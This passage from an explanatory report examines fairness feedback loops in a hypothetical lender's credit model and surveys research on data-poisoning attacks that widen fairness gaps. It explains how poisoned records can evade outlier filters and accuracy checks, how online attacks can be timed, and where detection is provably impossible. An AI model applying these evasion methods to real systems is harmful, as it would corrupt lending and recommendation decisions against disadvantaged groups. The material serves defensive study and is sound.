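An operator could easily miss this decline. When Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels, it appeared almost perfectly accurate, with no equalized odds gap. The decline showed only on test data held out from the original dataset. A lender that fills in outcomes this way therefore needs a test set containing only real repayment outcomes.

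Their remedy, called STAR, changes how the classifier samples its training data. For each training batch, it draws more examples than it needs, usually 25% more, and sorts them by group and label. It then tries to take equal numbers from each combination and fills any remaining places at random. In the chains of classifiers, STAR reduced unfairness on three of the four datasets. It did not help on FairFace, because the generator produced too few usable faces from six of the seven racial groups. On one set of digits, the equalized odds gap began to widen after generation 15 while the demographic parity gap kept narrowing.

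Training on an even mix of real and synthetic data slowed the decline and greatly improved the classifiers' performance compared with synthetic data alone. A lender that fills in only some outcomes should therefore expect less damage than occurred in these chains.

Model-generated labels can also make decisions too generous. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, modelled applicants who improve their features to satisfy the latest version of a model. The model labels these applicants as qualified, so the next training set contains more positive examples and the next version accepts more people. With 5 human-labelled examples for every 100 labelled by the model, acceptance tended towards 100% on many datasets. The share of applicants who were actually qualified could still fall, because easier acceptance gave them less reason to improve. Enforcing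 a fairness rule at every round did not necessarily help the disadvantaged group in the long run.

### How a fair lending rule can lower credit scores

Decisions can also change the people whom the system will later assess. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and that defaulting lowers it by 150. If r is the borrower's chance of repaying, the expected change in score is

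75 × r − 150 × (1 − r),

which is positive only when r exceeds two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at r = 80%. If it simply maximises profit, it lends only to people whose scores will rise on average.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates, so the bank must refuse profitable applicants in the higher-scoring group or approve riskier ones in the lower-scoring group. The second option is cheaper if the lower-scoring group is small. Loans to people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying cost the bank money but still raise the borrowers' scores on average. Below 67%, each additional loan is expected to lower the group's average score, and enough of these loans can cancel the gains from safer ones.

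Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. With the four-to-one loss ratio, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black consumers, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation did not. At a ratio of ten to one, the bank was so cautious that none of the three rules lowered that average. But they also show that in some populations equal opportunity causes harm where demographic parity helps, and that it can lead to fewer loans for the disadvantaged group than profit maximisation would.

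Fairness rules help in more cases when a bank underestimates a group's scores, because it then lends that group too little. Such underestimates can arise because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a bank that trains on its own decisions without correcting for this has more reason to adopt a fairness rule. However, these results cover only one round of lending and assume that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged.

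Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, used the same lending model to ask when a fairer rule also leaves the lender no worse off. They considered rules that weigh the lender's losses against the refusal rate of the worse-off group. Suppose refusals cost the lender nothing and repaying a loan makes people better risks. Then, if a rule gives fairness a very small weight, some larger weight would leave the lender or the group better off, and neither worse off, once scores have adjusted. Simulations with US credit scores supported this result.

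The result changes if the lender measures its losses by prediction errors. A borrower who defaults becomes easier to classify as a bad risk, so the lender's accuracy can improve because its customers' finances got worse. Better accuracy after a fairness intervention is therefore not evidence that the intervention helped applicants.

Ignoring group membership does not prevent lasting gaps either. In *Unintended Selection*, Raab and Liu modelled separate communities under a single lending rule that did not consider group membership. People in each community copied whatever seemed to work for their neighbours. Gaps between communities in the share of people able to repay could persist indefinitely, even when the communities differed only in that share at the start.

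### How to find a loop

The operator can begin by listing the outcomes it observes only after a favourable decision. For the lender, these include repayment, late payment and early settlement. An assistant that learns from user ratings similarly gets ratings only for the answers it gave. As Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, retraining creates no loop of this kind if records enter the training set regardless of the decision. They distinguish five kinds of loop by what the decision affects, which gives the lender a checklist:

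| What the decision affects | Example at the lender | What the lender could compare |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Only approved applicants can repay | Predicted and actual repayment among randomly approved applicants |
| Who applies | Refused members of group B stop applying | Reapplication rates in each group |
| People's circumstances | A loan pays for training that raises income | Later incomes of people just above and just below the cutoff |
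| Recorded features | A default lowers the borrower's credit score | Score changes after approval in each group |
| The outcome itself | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Defaults among similar borrowers on different rates |

The lender can simulate these effects before release. *FairSense* (2025) describes this approach for a lending system, where the strength of the feedback loop depends on factors such as the approval threshold and how far a default lowers a score. A simulation puts no borrower at risk, but the accuracy of its results depends on the accuracy of the assumed values.

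Lending to a random sample of rejected applicants gives direct evidence of whether they would repay. Over five months, the lender refuses about 18,000 people in group A and 2,150 in group B. Suppose it picks 200 at random from each group and lends to them anyway. The model predicted that 78% of those from group A and 55% of those from group B would repay, but 79% and 68% do. The margin of error for group B is about 6.5 points at 95% confidence, so chance is unlikely to explain the 13-point difference. The model has been underrating the group B applicants it rejects. A general change in the economy would probably also have shown up among ordinary borrowers.

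The lender can then train one version of the model with these extra records and one without, and compare their fairness gaps on the same applicants. Each extra record should be weighted by the number of refused applicants it represents, which is 90 in group A and about 11 in group B. If the gaps differ clearly, the missing outcomes were distorting the model.

The cost is moderate in this example. About 294 of the 400 extra borrowers repay and 106 default. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender's net loss equals the profit on about 130 repaid loans, or 0.5% of its profit over the five months. The lender also has to wait until the loans fall due, and may have retrained the model several times by then.

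The ethical objection is that the lender exposes people to harm to collect data. About 63 of the 200 borrowers from group B default on loans made against the model's recommendation. With the score changes Liu and colleagues assumed, the 200 gain about 4 points on average, but each of the 63 loses 150. Which of two similar applicants gets a loan also depends on chance. Valdrighi and colleagues note that such exploration is harder to defend in other settings, such as deciding bail by a coin flip.

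Refusing everyone below the cutoff also does harm, since 68% of those refused in group B would have repaid. The lender can reduce the risk by offering smaller loans or by sampling only applicants just below the cutoff. But if it samples only near the cutoff, it would learn nothing about the self-employed applicants whom the model wrongly rates at 50%.

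## Assessing what poisoned data can do to a classifier

An attacker may need only a few false records to distort a lender's data. Suppose the lender trains a model on one month's decisions instead of on repayments, and someone adds 100 false refusals to group B's 1,000 records. The group's recorded approval rate falls from 57% (570 of 1,000) to 51.8% (570 of 1,100), so the recorded gap between the groups' approval rates rises from 3 to 8.2 percentage points. The overall approval rate falls only from 59.7% to 59.1%. Small groups are easy targets because a few false records can make up a large share of their data. Here they make up 9% of group B's records but only 1% of the total.

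A model trained on these records learns which applicant profiles to approve, so it may not reproduce the 8.2-point gap. The effect depends on which profiles the false applicants have. Suppose a simple model approves a profile if the lender approved more than half of the past applicants who had it. In group B, 100 people share a profile, and the lender approved 80 of them. If all 100 false refusals copy that profile, its recorded approval rate drops to 40% (80 of 200). The model then refuses everyone with that profile, and group B's approval rate falls by 10 points. If the attacker instead spreads the false refusals evenly over ten profiles of 100 people each, this profile's rate falls only to 73% (80 of 110). The model then changes its decision only for profiles where the lender had approved between 50% and 55% of applicants.

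### What the attacker wants, can change and must know

An attacker who wants to widen a fairness gap usually tries to keep overall accuracy steady, as did the contractor who hid a rival's bid from a spam filter's users. In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) suggest that some attackers could profit from biased credit decisions, and that others might want to make a government agency's model look unfair to discredit it.

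Experiments on such attacks differ in what they let the attacker change:

- **Adding records.** The attacker invents people and chooses their features and outcomes, as a broker could by submitting fabricated applications.
- **Choosing the sample.** The attacker uses only genuine records but decides which ones enter the training data. An employee who prepares the data could do this.
- **Changing labels.** The attacker also alters recorded outcomes, for example by marking a repaid loan as a default.
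- **Changing features.** The attacker alters what a record says about a person, such as their employment status.

In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) judge sampling and labelling attacks to be more realistic than forged applications, because an insider may be able to leave out records but not invent them.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the type of model and the learning algorithm. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only similar data, trains a substitute model on it, prepares poisoned records that work against the substitute, and relies on the damage carrying over to the real system. Chang and colleagues assume a well-informed attacker, who knows the clean data, the model's structure and settings, and any fairness rule the operator enforces.

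Most of these papers give the attacker's budget as the ratio of poisoned to genuine records. A budget of 10% therefore means a poisoning rate of 9.1% (10 records in 110), and a budget of 100% means that half the training data is poisoned.

The attacker looks for the set of poisoned records, within the budget, that makes the trained model do the most harm on clean data. This puts one optimisation problem inside another, because the operator will choose whichever model best fits the genuine and poisoned records together. Testing each candidate set exactly would mean retraining the model every time, so the published attacks use approximations.

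### Early attacks on fairness

The attack in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) targets the ratio of the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions to the other group's. A US employment guideline treats a ratio of at least 0.8 as acceptable. In the lender's poisoned records, the ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.86, so the records would pass that check even though the gap between the two rates exceeds the lender's own tolerance of 5 points.

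They tested the attack on the COMPAS data, which record whether 6,167 people in Broward County, Florida, were rearrested within two years. Both the white-box and black-box versions made the model less fair, with a smaller effect on accuracy. Once poisoned records exceeded about 20%, the black-box version became erratic and sometimes reduced accuracy enough for an operator to notice easily. An attack designed only to reduce accuracy did much less harm to fairness.

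The attack's effect also depended on the type of model. Solans and colleagues designed poisoned records to attack logistic regression, which scores people by a weighted sum of their features. The same records also worked well against support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers, but had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

In a further test on 2,000 artificial records, the gap widened mainly because the model gave favourable decisions to undeserving members of the advantaged group. It rejected fewer deserving members of the disadvantaged group than before, so a lender that checked only for wrongful refusals in the disadvantaged group would miss such an attack.

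Mehrabi and colleagues developed two other attacks and tested them on COMPAS, German credit records and a survey of drug use, with gender as the group. Their anchoring attack places false records close to a real person's record, with the same group but the opposite outcome. In lending data, it might add false records of approved men who resemble a rejected man, and of rejected women who resemble an approved woman. Their influence attack strengthens the statistical link between group membership and the model's scores, and has a setting that controls how much it harms fairness relative to accuracy. Both attacks keep the false records within limits that an anomaly detector would not flag. The influence attack damaged fairness the most, while the anchoring attack was faster to compute and usually reduced accuracy less.

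Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, later tested the anchoring attack on more types of model, with as many poisoned records as real ones. On COMPAS, one version widened the gap in favourable predictions by 61 points for logistic regression and cut its accuracy by 13 points. It narrowed the gap by 6 points for a decision tree trained on the same data. An attacker who guesses the wrong type of model may therefore achieve nothing or make the system slightly fairer.

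### When a fairness constraint helps the attacker

Chang and colleagues found that poisoned data can damage a model trained to be fair more easily than one trained without a fairness constraint, because the constraint gives extra weight to small groups.

The earlier lending example shows why. The model approves 24 of the 160 people in group B who would default, or 15%, the same rate as in group A. Suppose an attacker adds 100 genuine records of group B borrowers who looked highly creditworthy but defaulted. These records make up 1% of the data, so a model trained only for accuracy can ignore them as noise, but they make up 38% of group B's recorded defaulters. If the model approves all 100, its approval rate among those defaulters appears to be 48% (124 of 260), against 15% in group A. To restore equalized odds, the model must reject reliable people in group B who resemble the added borrowers,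 or approve many more defaulters in group A.

Chang and colleagues tested this on logistic regression models trained on COMPAS, with race as the group and a poisoning budget of 10%. The table shows the largest difference, in percentage points, between the two groups' error rates on clean test data. Each attack column gives the strongest result among the attacks they tried.

| Constraint during training | No attack | Attacker chooses the sample | Attacker can also flip labels |
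|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 26 | 28 |
| Gap of at most 10 points | 11 | 29 | 28 |
| Gap of at most 1 point | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| No gap at all | 7 | 53 | 55 |

The constraints worked well without an attack, but under attack every constrained model ended up at least as unfair as the unconstrained one. The strictest constraint, which used the after-training correction of Hardt and colleagues, did worst. Letting the attacker also flip labels added little harm, so an insider who can only select records may be nearly as dangerous as one who can falsify outcomes.

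The models still met their constraints on the poisoned training data. An operator who checked fairness only there would have found nothing wrong.

The attack put most of its records in the smallest combination of group and outcome, as in the lender example. Unconstrained models misclassified almost all the poisoned records, so they effectively ignored them. The model with a 1-point limit classified about 20% of them correctly at this budget and almost 40% at twice the budget. As it fitted more of the poisoned records, it lost accuracy on genuine ones. At the larger budget, the fair models were hardly more accurate than a rule that always predicts the more common outcome. Most of this loss fell on the majority group, whereas attacks on the unconstrained model hurt the minority more.

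The experiment probably overstates the danger. Chang and colleagues removed the hardest cases from the clean training data and the test data but let the attacker use them, so the attacker could add people unlike anyone in the clean set. Adding even a random selection of those hard cases raised the 1-point model's gap from 6 to 13.

The effect of poisoning also depends on the fairness measure. Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, ran sampling attacks on COMPAS with the same 10% budget but a different type of model. When the model had to satisfy equalized odds, they too found that a stricter limit could leave a larger gap after the attack. The gap rose from 8.2 to 18.5 points under a 5-point limit, but only from 10.8 to 12.6 under a 12-point limit. When the model had to satisfy demographic parity instead, the same kind of attack had little effect.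 The gap rose from 9.5 to 9.9 points under the 5-point limit and from 17.5 to 19.5 under the looser one.

A likely reason is that demographic parity ignores recorded outcomes, so the attacker has to shift the approval rate of the whole group and can't concentrate on a small set such as group B's defaulters. For the lender, 100 added records then carry a weight of 9% instead of 38%. The protection is only partial, however. When Van and colleagues let the attacker alter a feature in each poisoned record, the demographic parity gap under the 5-point limit rose from 9.5 to 15.9 points.

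### How much poison it takes, and who would notice

Chan and Tong report the largest effects of any of these papers. They describe their attack as stealthy and say it injects "a small fraction" of false records while preserving performance. But their tabulated results use a budget of 100%, or one poisoned record for every real one. Each cell below gives the change in the gap in favourable predictions, then the change in accuracy, both in percentage points.

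| Type of model | German credit | Drug use | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | +27, −41 | +78, −41 | +78, −42 |
| Logistic regression | +78, −24 | +79, −24 | +77, −28 |
| Decision tree | +64, −22 | +58, −21 | +78, −31 |
| Nearest neighbours | +15, −19 | +67, −25 | +11, −4 |

Accuracy fell by more than 20 points in ten of the twelve cases. Any operator who tested the model on clean records would notice such a drop, even without measuring fairness. In the only case where accuracy fell by less than 5 points, the gap also grew the least.

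This trade-off follows from the attack's goal, which is to make the model decide by group alone. Chan and Tong prove that a naive Bayes classifier will end up doing this if the attacker can add unlimited records. In their COMPAS data, the positive outcome occurs in 65% of one gender group and 53% of the other. A model that predicted it for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second would be right only about 51% of the time, so the attack can't reach its goal on such data and also keep the model accurate.

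Chan and Tong also plot results for smaller budgets, where their attack still generally harmed fairness more than competing attacks did. Van and colleagues give exact figures at several budgets for one of their sampling attacks, which was weighted mostly towards reducing accuracy. The model was trained under a constraint that limited its equalized odds gap to 7 points on the training data.

| Budget | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap (points) |
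|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.9% | 8.6 |
| 2.5% | 88.2% | 8.6 |
| 5% | 82.1% | 8.2 |
| 10% | 80.9% | 11.6 |
| 15% | 79.9% | 13.4 |

Accuracy dropped well before the gap widened, so an ordinary performance check would have given the earlier warning. Directing the attack entirely at fairness shifted the damage from accuracy to fairness only somewhat. At a budget of 10%, the gap rose to 16.4 points, but accuracy still fell by 11.6 points. Altering features worked much better for the attacker, raising the gap to 21.5 points while accuracy fell by only 4.5. An attack can therefore be fairly inconspicuous, but in these tests the attacker had to be able to edit records as well as select them.

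Accuracy checks protect the lender less than these experiments suggest, because group B makes up only a tenth of its applicants. Suppose poisoned data led the model to refuse everyone in group B and left group A's decisions unchanged. If a decision counts as correct when it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default, the share of correct decisions would fall by only about 5 points, from 67.1% to 61.9%.

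The lender couldn't observe even that drop, because it sees repayment only among the people it approves. Their repayment rate would rise from 97.3% to 97.5%, since group B's borrowers default slightly more often. The poisoned model would therefore look like a small improvement on the measure the lender watches most closely. Meanwhile, the approval gap would grow from 3 points to 60.

### Fake users in recommender systems

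A recommender system's data is easier for an attacker to reach than a lender's records, since anyone can open an account and rate things. In *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Wang and Ge (2026) studied attackers who add fake users to make recommendations worse for one gender than for the other. Wang and Ge suggest that a competitor might do this to damage a platform's reputation or get its owner into legal trouble.

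Their attacker does not know how the target system works but can see the ratings other users have given. The attacker trains a substitute recommender, then uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to choose each fake user's items and stated gender. The stated gender matters because a system trained to be fair may use that field. On one of the data sets, the attack worked fairly well even when the attacker saw only 30% of the training data.

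Wang and Ge added 180 fake users to the 6,040 real ones in MovieLens, a set of film ratings, and 60 to the 587 in data from Last.fm, a music service, increases of about 3% and 10%. The attack made every recommender they tested less fair, including those trained to be fair. On average, the gap in ranking quality between men and women grew by 297% for ordinary recommenders and by 1,260% for the fairness-trained ones.

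These percentages look alarming partly because the gaps started near zero. For one recommender on MovieLens, the gap in precision (the share of 50 recommended films that the user chose) rose by 150%, from 0.06 to 0.15 percentage points. That is a rise from 0.03 to 0.075 of a film in each list of 50. The gap grew because men's recommendations improved slightly while women's hardly changed.

The effect was larger on Last.fm, where the attack budget was also larger. In one fairness-trained recommender, the average number of suitable songs in a list of 50 fell from 4.5 to 3.8 for women and from 5.0 to 4.7 for men. Fairness training had nearly removed the gap in ranking quality between women and men, but after the attack the gap was almost as large as in the recommender's ordinary version.

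Less suitable attacks sometimes backfired. An older method, which Wang and Ge adapted to target fairness, narrowed some of the gaps in the same recommender.

### Attacks spread over a stream

In the attacks described so far, the attacker adds all the poisoned records before training begins. If a system keeps updating, the attacker can act repeatedly, see how the model responds and adjust, but must decide what to do with each batch before seeing the next one.

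Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat this as a control problem, similar to steering a ship through unpredictable currents. At each step a genuine record arrives. The attacker sees the record and the current model, and can alter the record before the system learns from it:

next model = update(current model, altered record).

Each step has a cost to the attacker,

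cost = w × (distance of the model from the attacker's goal) + (size of the alteration),

where w sets how much the attacker cares about the goal compared with the effort or risk of changing records. The goal could be a particular model, any model far from the honest one, or a backdoor. The attacker tries to minimise the total cost over time, counting each later step at a fraction g of the step before it.

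To calculate the best plan, the attacker would need to know what kinds of record will arrive and how often. Instead, the attacker estimates this from the records seen so far, plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and replans when the next record arrives. Engineers use this method, called model predictive control, in cars, aircraft and chemical plants. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on artificial and real data, it produced nearly optimal attacks.

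They also prove a limit on how much the attacker loses by having to estimate:

extra cost ≤ g × C × e / (1 − g)²,

where C is the highest possible cost of one step and e measures how far the estimated mix of records is from the true one. If only a fixed number of different records can occur, a bound on e shrinks with the square root of the number observed, so four times as many observations halve it. An operator therefore can't rely for long on the attacker's ignorance of future data. The formula does not say much about very patient attackers, though. If g is 0.995, it is informative only when e is below about 0.005, because no plan can cost more than C / (1 − g) in total.

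An attacker can also make poisoning harder to detect by adding it gradually. Suppose the lender trains on each month's decisions, and an attacker adds 10 false refusals to group B's records in the first month, rising by 10 a month to 100 in the tenth. Group B's recorded approval rate falls by about half a point a month, from 57% to 51.8%. Chance typically moves the rate by 1.6 points, so no single month's drop would stand out. The lender would see the decline only by comparing the latest rate with the original one.

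### Timing, learning rates and batch size

The order of records matters when a system updates its existing model, because each update starts from the result of the last. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, tested which positions in a data stream an attacker would choose to alter. Their attacker knew all 400 records in advance and could alter a limited number of them, so the results show what a very well-informed attacker could do.

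The answer depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each record moves the model. Wang and Chaudhuri tried a constant rate, a rate that shrinks slowly (the starting value divided by the square root of the number of records so far) and one that shrinks fast (the starting value divided by that number). By the 400th record, the slowly shrinking rate is a twentieth of its starting value, and the fast one is a four-hundredth.

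When the attacker cared only about the final model, the best attacks on learners with a constant or slowly shrinking learning rate altered records near the end of the stream, because few later records remained to undo the effect. When the rate shrank quickly, the best attacks altered records at the start, because later records barely changed the model. When the attacker wanted to do harm throughout the stream, the best attacks usually altered records at the start, though on some data sets they spread their changes more widely.

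Learners whose learning rate shrank quickly were the most vulnerable. Attacks also worked better against the final model than against performance over the whole stream. Wang and Chaudhuri think both results occur because the model under attack depends heavily on a few records. They suggest averaging recent models as a defence, but did not test it. Attacks that ignored the order of the records did less damage, as did simply flipping labels.

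The lender's method of updating therefore affects when it is most exposed to poisoned data. If it adjusts last month's model at a constant rate and releases a version each quarter, the records that arrive just before the release have the most influence. If it retrains from scratch on all its records, their order hardly matters.

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied attackers who change labels in each batch and found that damage can appear suddenly. Their attacker shifts every label part of the way from its true value towards the value that a chosen target model would give. For a simple linear model trained on very large batches, the long-run result is

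d = 1 / (1 + C).

Here d is how far the model has moved from the honest version (0) to the attacker's target (1), and C is the penalty the attacker assigns to altering labels. Suppose the target reverses every decision the honest model makes. As C falls, the model's parameters move smoothly towards the target, but its decisions all stay correct until d reaches one half, and beyond that they are all wrong. An operator who monitored only accuracy would get no warning as the model approached this threshold.

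Small batches make the attack more effective. For an attacker who looks only one step ahead, Margiotta and colleagues derive

d = 1 / (1 + C × P / (P + 2)),

where P is the number of records in a batch. With C = 2, the results are:

| Records per batch | How far the average model moves towards the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 34% |
| Unlimited | 33% |

With the same penalty per alteration, the attacker pushes the model past the halfway point when it updates after every record, but falls well short when it updates in batches of ten. The attacker chooses one strength of alteration for each batch, so single-record batches let them push hardest on the records that move the model most. Models trained on small batches also fluctuate more, so their accuracy declines gradually instead of collapsing at a threshold.

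Short-sighted attacks also did surprisingly well. When properly tuned, they could match attacks that used full knowledge of the future stream, and they needed little computation. Experiments with neural networks on images of digits and everyday objects showed the same general pattern as the theory.

None of the three papers on streams measured a fairness gap. An attacker could aim for a model that differs from the honest one only in its decisions about group B, but nobody has shown that the threshold and the effect of batch size would be the same for that target. Margiotta and colleagues also mostly assume an attacker who can alter every label in a batch, which is far more access than a dishonest broker would have. With those reservations, a fraud detector that learns from each payment as it arrives is more exposed to such an attack than a lender that retrains once a month on thousands of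 records.

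## Knowing when poisoning cannot be detected from the data

Sometimes no analysis of the training data can expose poisoned records, because two different populations, each with a few forged records mixed in, can produce exactly the same data. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove this for systems trained to be both accurate and fair.

In their model, the attacker has the same small chance, alpha, of controlling each record. If alpha is 1%, the attacker controls about 100 of 10,000 records. The attacker can replace those with anything, including records of people who don't exist, but can't change the rest. The attacker also knows the population, the other records and the learning method, and has unlimited computing power. The lender sees only the final data set. The results also hold for a stronger attacker who can choose which records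 to replace.

### Two populations that yield the same records

The proof uses two populations that need different decisions. Suppose applicants have one of four profiles. In both populations, everyone with profile 1 belongs to group A and repays, and everyone with profile 2 belongs to group B and defaults. The populations differ only in profiles 3 and 4, which are rare. In population 1, people with profile 3 belong to group B and repay, while people with profile 4 belong to group A and default. In population 2, people with profile 3 belong to group A and default, while people with profile 4 belong to group B and repay.

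In each population, the attacker forges records that would be genuine in the other. The table shows the average result for 10,000 records, with genuine records first and forged ones second.

| Profile | Group and outcome | Population 1 | Population 2 | What the lender sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, repaid | 8,860 + 0 | 8,860 + 0 | 8,860 |
| 2 | B, defaulted | 940 + 0 | 940 + 0 | 940 |
| 3 | B, repaid | 50 + 0 | 0 + 50 | 50 |
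| 3 | A, defaulted | 0 + 50 | 50 + 0 | 50 |
| 4 | A, defaulted | 50 + 0 | 0 + 50 | 50 |
| 4 | B, repaid | 0 + 50 | 50 + 0 | 50 |

The lender has to choose between two rules that both approve profile 1 and refuse profile 2. Rule 1 also approves profile 3 and refuses profile 4, while rule 2 does the reverse. Rule 1 makes no mistakes in population 1 and gets 100 of the 9,900 genuine applicants wrong in population 2. Since the records look the same for both populations, any learning method picks rule 1 equally often in each. It therefore picks the wrong rule at least half the time in at least one of them. A million records would not help, because they would have the same proportions.

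The wrong rule is also less fair. In population 1, rule 1 approves 99.4% of group A and 5.1% of group B, a gap of 94.4 percentage points. Rule 2 approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B, so its gap is 5.6 points wider.

### How large the hidden gap can be

In general, Konstantinov and Lampert's first theorem gives

excess gap in approval rates ≥ α / (2 × P0 × P1 × (1 − α)),

where P0 is the smaller group's share of the population and P1 the larger group's. The excess is measured against a better rule that the lender could have chosen, and the bound stops at 1, or 100 points. The wrong rule also makes more errors, by at least α / (1 − α) unless the smaller group is very small. That part is a classic result, which *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates: to guarantee an error rate below ε, a learner needs the attacker's share to be below ε / (1 +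 ε).

Another of their theorems is more worrying for an operator who monitors accuracy. It describes cases in which the chosen rule is as accurate as any available rule, and yet

excess gap in approval rates ≥ α / (2 × P0),

again up to 100 points. With alpha at 1%, the two bounds are as follows, in percentage points.

| Smaller group's share | Excess gap, with some loss of accuracy | Excess gap, with no loss of accuracy |
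|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 2% | 25.8 | 25.0 |
| 1% | 51.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 100 |

Similar bounds hold for equal opportunity, but they depend on how many people in the smaller group would repay. At the invented lender, such people make up 8.4% of all applicants, which gives bounds of 6.0 points with some loss of accuracy and 5.4 points with none.

These figures are worst cases and do not predict what would happen to a particular lender. The theorems show that for every learning method there is a population, a set of permitted rules and an attacker for which the excess gap is at least this large, with probability at least one half. The populations in the proof are very unusual, since even the best rule leaves a gap of 94.4 points. The limited choice of rules also matters, because a lender that could approve both rare profiles would have a gap of 94.9 points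 in either population, only 0.6 points more than the best rule.

Konstantinov and Lampert also prove a limit on the damage. They consider a learner that minimises its error rate plus a weight times its fairness gap, both measured on the tampered records. With enough data, this total exceeds the best possible value by at most an amount that depends on alpha and the group's share in the same way as the lower bounds do. But the constants are large. With alpha at 1% and a group share of 10%, the proof allows an excess of 3 points plus 92 points times the weight, so it rules out very little for the lender.

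### What randomized decisions can rescue

The lender in the four-profile example can reduce its worst-case error by tossing a coin for each applicant with profile 3 or 4. It then makes about 50 mistakes among 9,900 applicants in either population, instead of risking 100 in one of them. The excess gap also halves, to 2.8 points. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) gives a general method that halves the unavoidable error in this way when there is no fairness constraint.

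*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to fair learning. The learner mostly follows a fixed rule, but with some probability it decides by a weighted coin toss instead. It can use different probabilities for each group. The learner has to satisfy a fairness measure on the tampered records, and Blum and colleagues ask how much less accurate this makes it on genuine people than the best fair rule.

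| Fairness measure | Worst-case loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Of order α |
| Calibration, if the learner can redraw its score bands after the attack | At most of order α |
| Equal opportunity | Of order √α |
| Equalized odds | A fixed amount, even for small α |
| Predictive parity (approvals equally reliable in both groups) | A fixed amount, even for small α |

"Of order" leaves out constant factors, so these rates describe how fast the loss shrinks as the attacker's share, α, falls, but don't give a lender the actual percentage lost. If the attacker's share falls from 1% to 0.01%, a loss of order α falls a hundredfold, but a loss of order √α falls only tenfold.

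Demographic parity does well because an attacker can easily distort a small group's approval rate, but the lender can correct it with little loss of accuracy. Suppose a fair rule approves 60% of each group, and the attacker replaces 100 of 10,000 records with forged group B applicants whom the rule would approve. Group B now appears to have 694 approvals among 1,090 people, or 63.7%. The lender can restore parity in its records by refusing a random 5.8% of the group B applicants it would otherwise approve. This affects about 34 genuine applicants, so accuracy falls by at most 0.35 percentage points.

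Equal opportunity is harder to restore. If forged records make it appear that the lender approves too few of group B's good borrowers, the lender can respond by approving some refused applicants at random, but many of them would default. Equalized odds is harder still, because when group B is about as small as the attacker's share of the data, the attacker can give it almost any apparent error rates, and the lender then has to match those rates in group A. This ranking fits the experiments by Van and colleagues, in which poisoning did more harm under equalized odds than under demographic parity.

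Randomization protects accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee fairness to real applicants. In the example, the correction brings group B's rate back to 60% in the tampered records. Among genuine applicants, the rate was already 60%, and the correction lowers it to 56.5%, creating a 3.5-point gap where there was none.

### Evidence from outside the data set

The impossibility results assume that the lender has a single data set of unknown quality. Konstantinov and Lampert note that even a small amount of trusted data can help a great deal. In the four-profile example, one verified record with profile 3 or 4 would show which population the lender faces. About 1% of genuine applicants have these profiles, so a random sample of 300 verified records would include at least one such record about 95% of the time.

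Data from several independent sources can also help. *FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) compares every pair of sources, such as a lender's branches. It calculates how much the fairness or accuracy of any permitted classifier could differ between the two sources, and how much their group sizes differ. It then drops the sources that differ most from the others. With enough data, this protects both fairness and accuracy as long as fewer than half of the sources are corrupt. A dishonest branch can still make changes too small to stand out, but they are also too small to do much harm.

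### Poisoned records that pass outlier filters

Poisoned data can escape common checks even when detection is possible in principle. Many operators delete unusual records before training, such as those far from the average of their class or those that a first model fits badly. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks that get past five such filters. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the error of a linear spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

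One technique Koh and colleagues use is to place poisoned records close together. A typical filter removes any record far from its fifth-nearest neighbour. It would remove a single strange loan application but keep six nearly identical ones, because each has five close neighbours. Other filters compare records with class averages, which a few clustered records barely change. To evade these filters, Koh and colleagues search for the most harmful records that stay within the filter's limits.

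They also evaded filters that remove records the model fits poorly. They first looked for a model that fit the training data well but performed badly on new data, then chose poisoned records that would lead the learner to that model. The poisoned records fit the resulting model, so they don't look like errors. Stronger regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit individual records, sometimes increased the damage because the model was less able to fit the few poisoned records without changing its other decisions.

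Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. They measured the overall error of linear models but not fairness. The filters stopped all the older attacks tried in the study, so filtering remains useful against attackers who don't plan for it.

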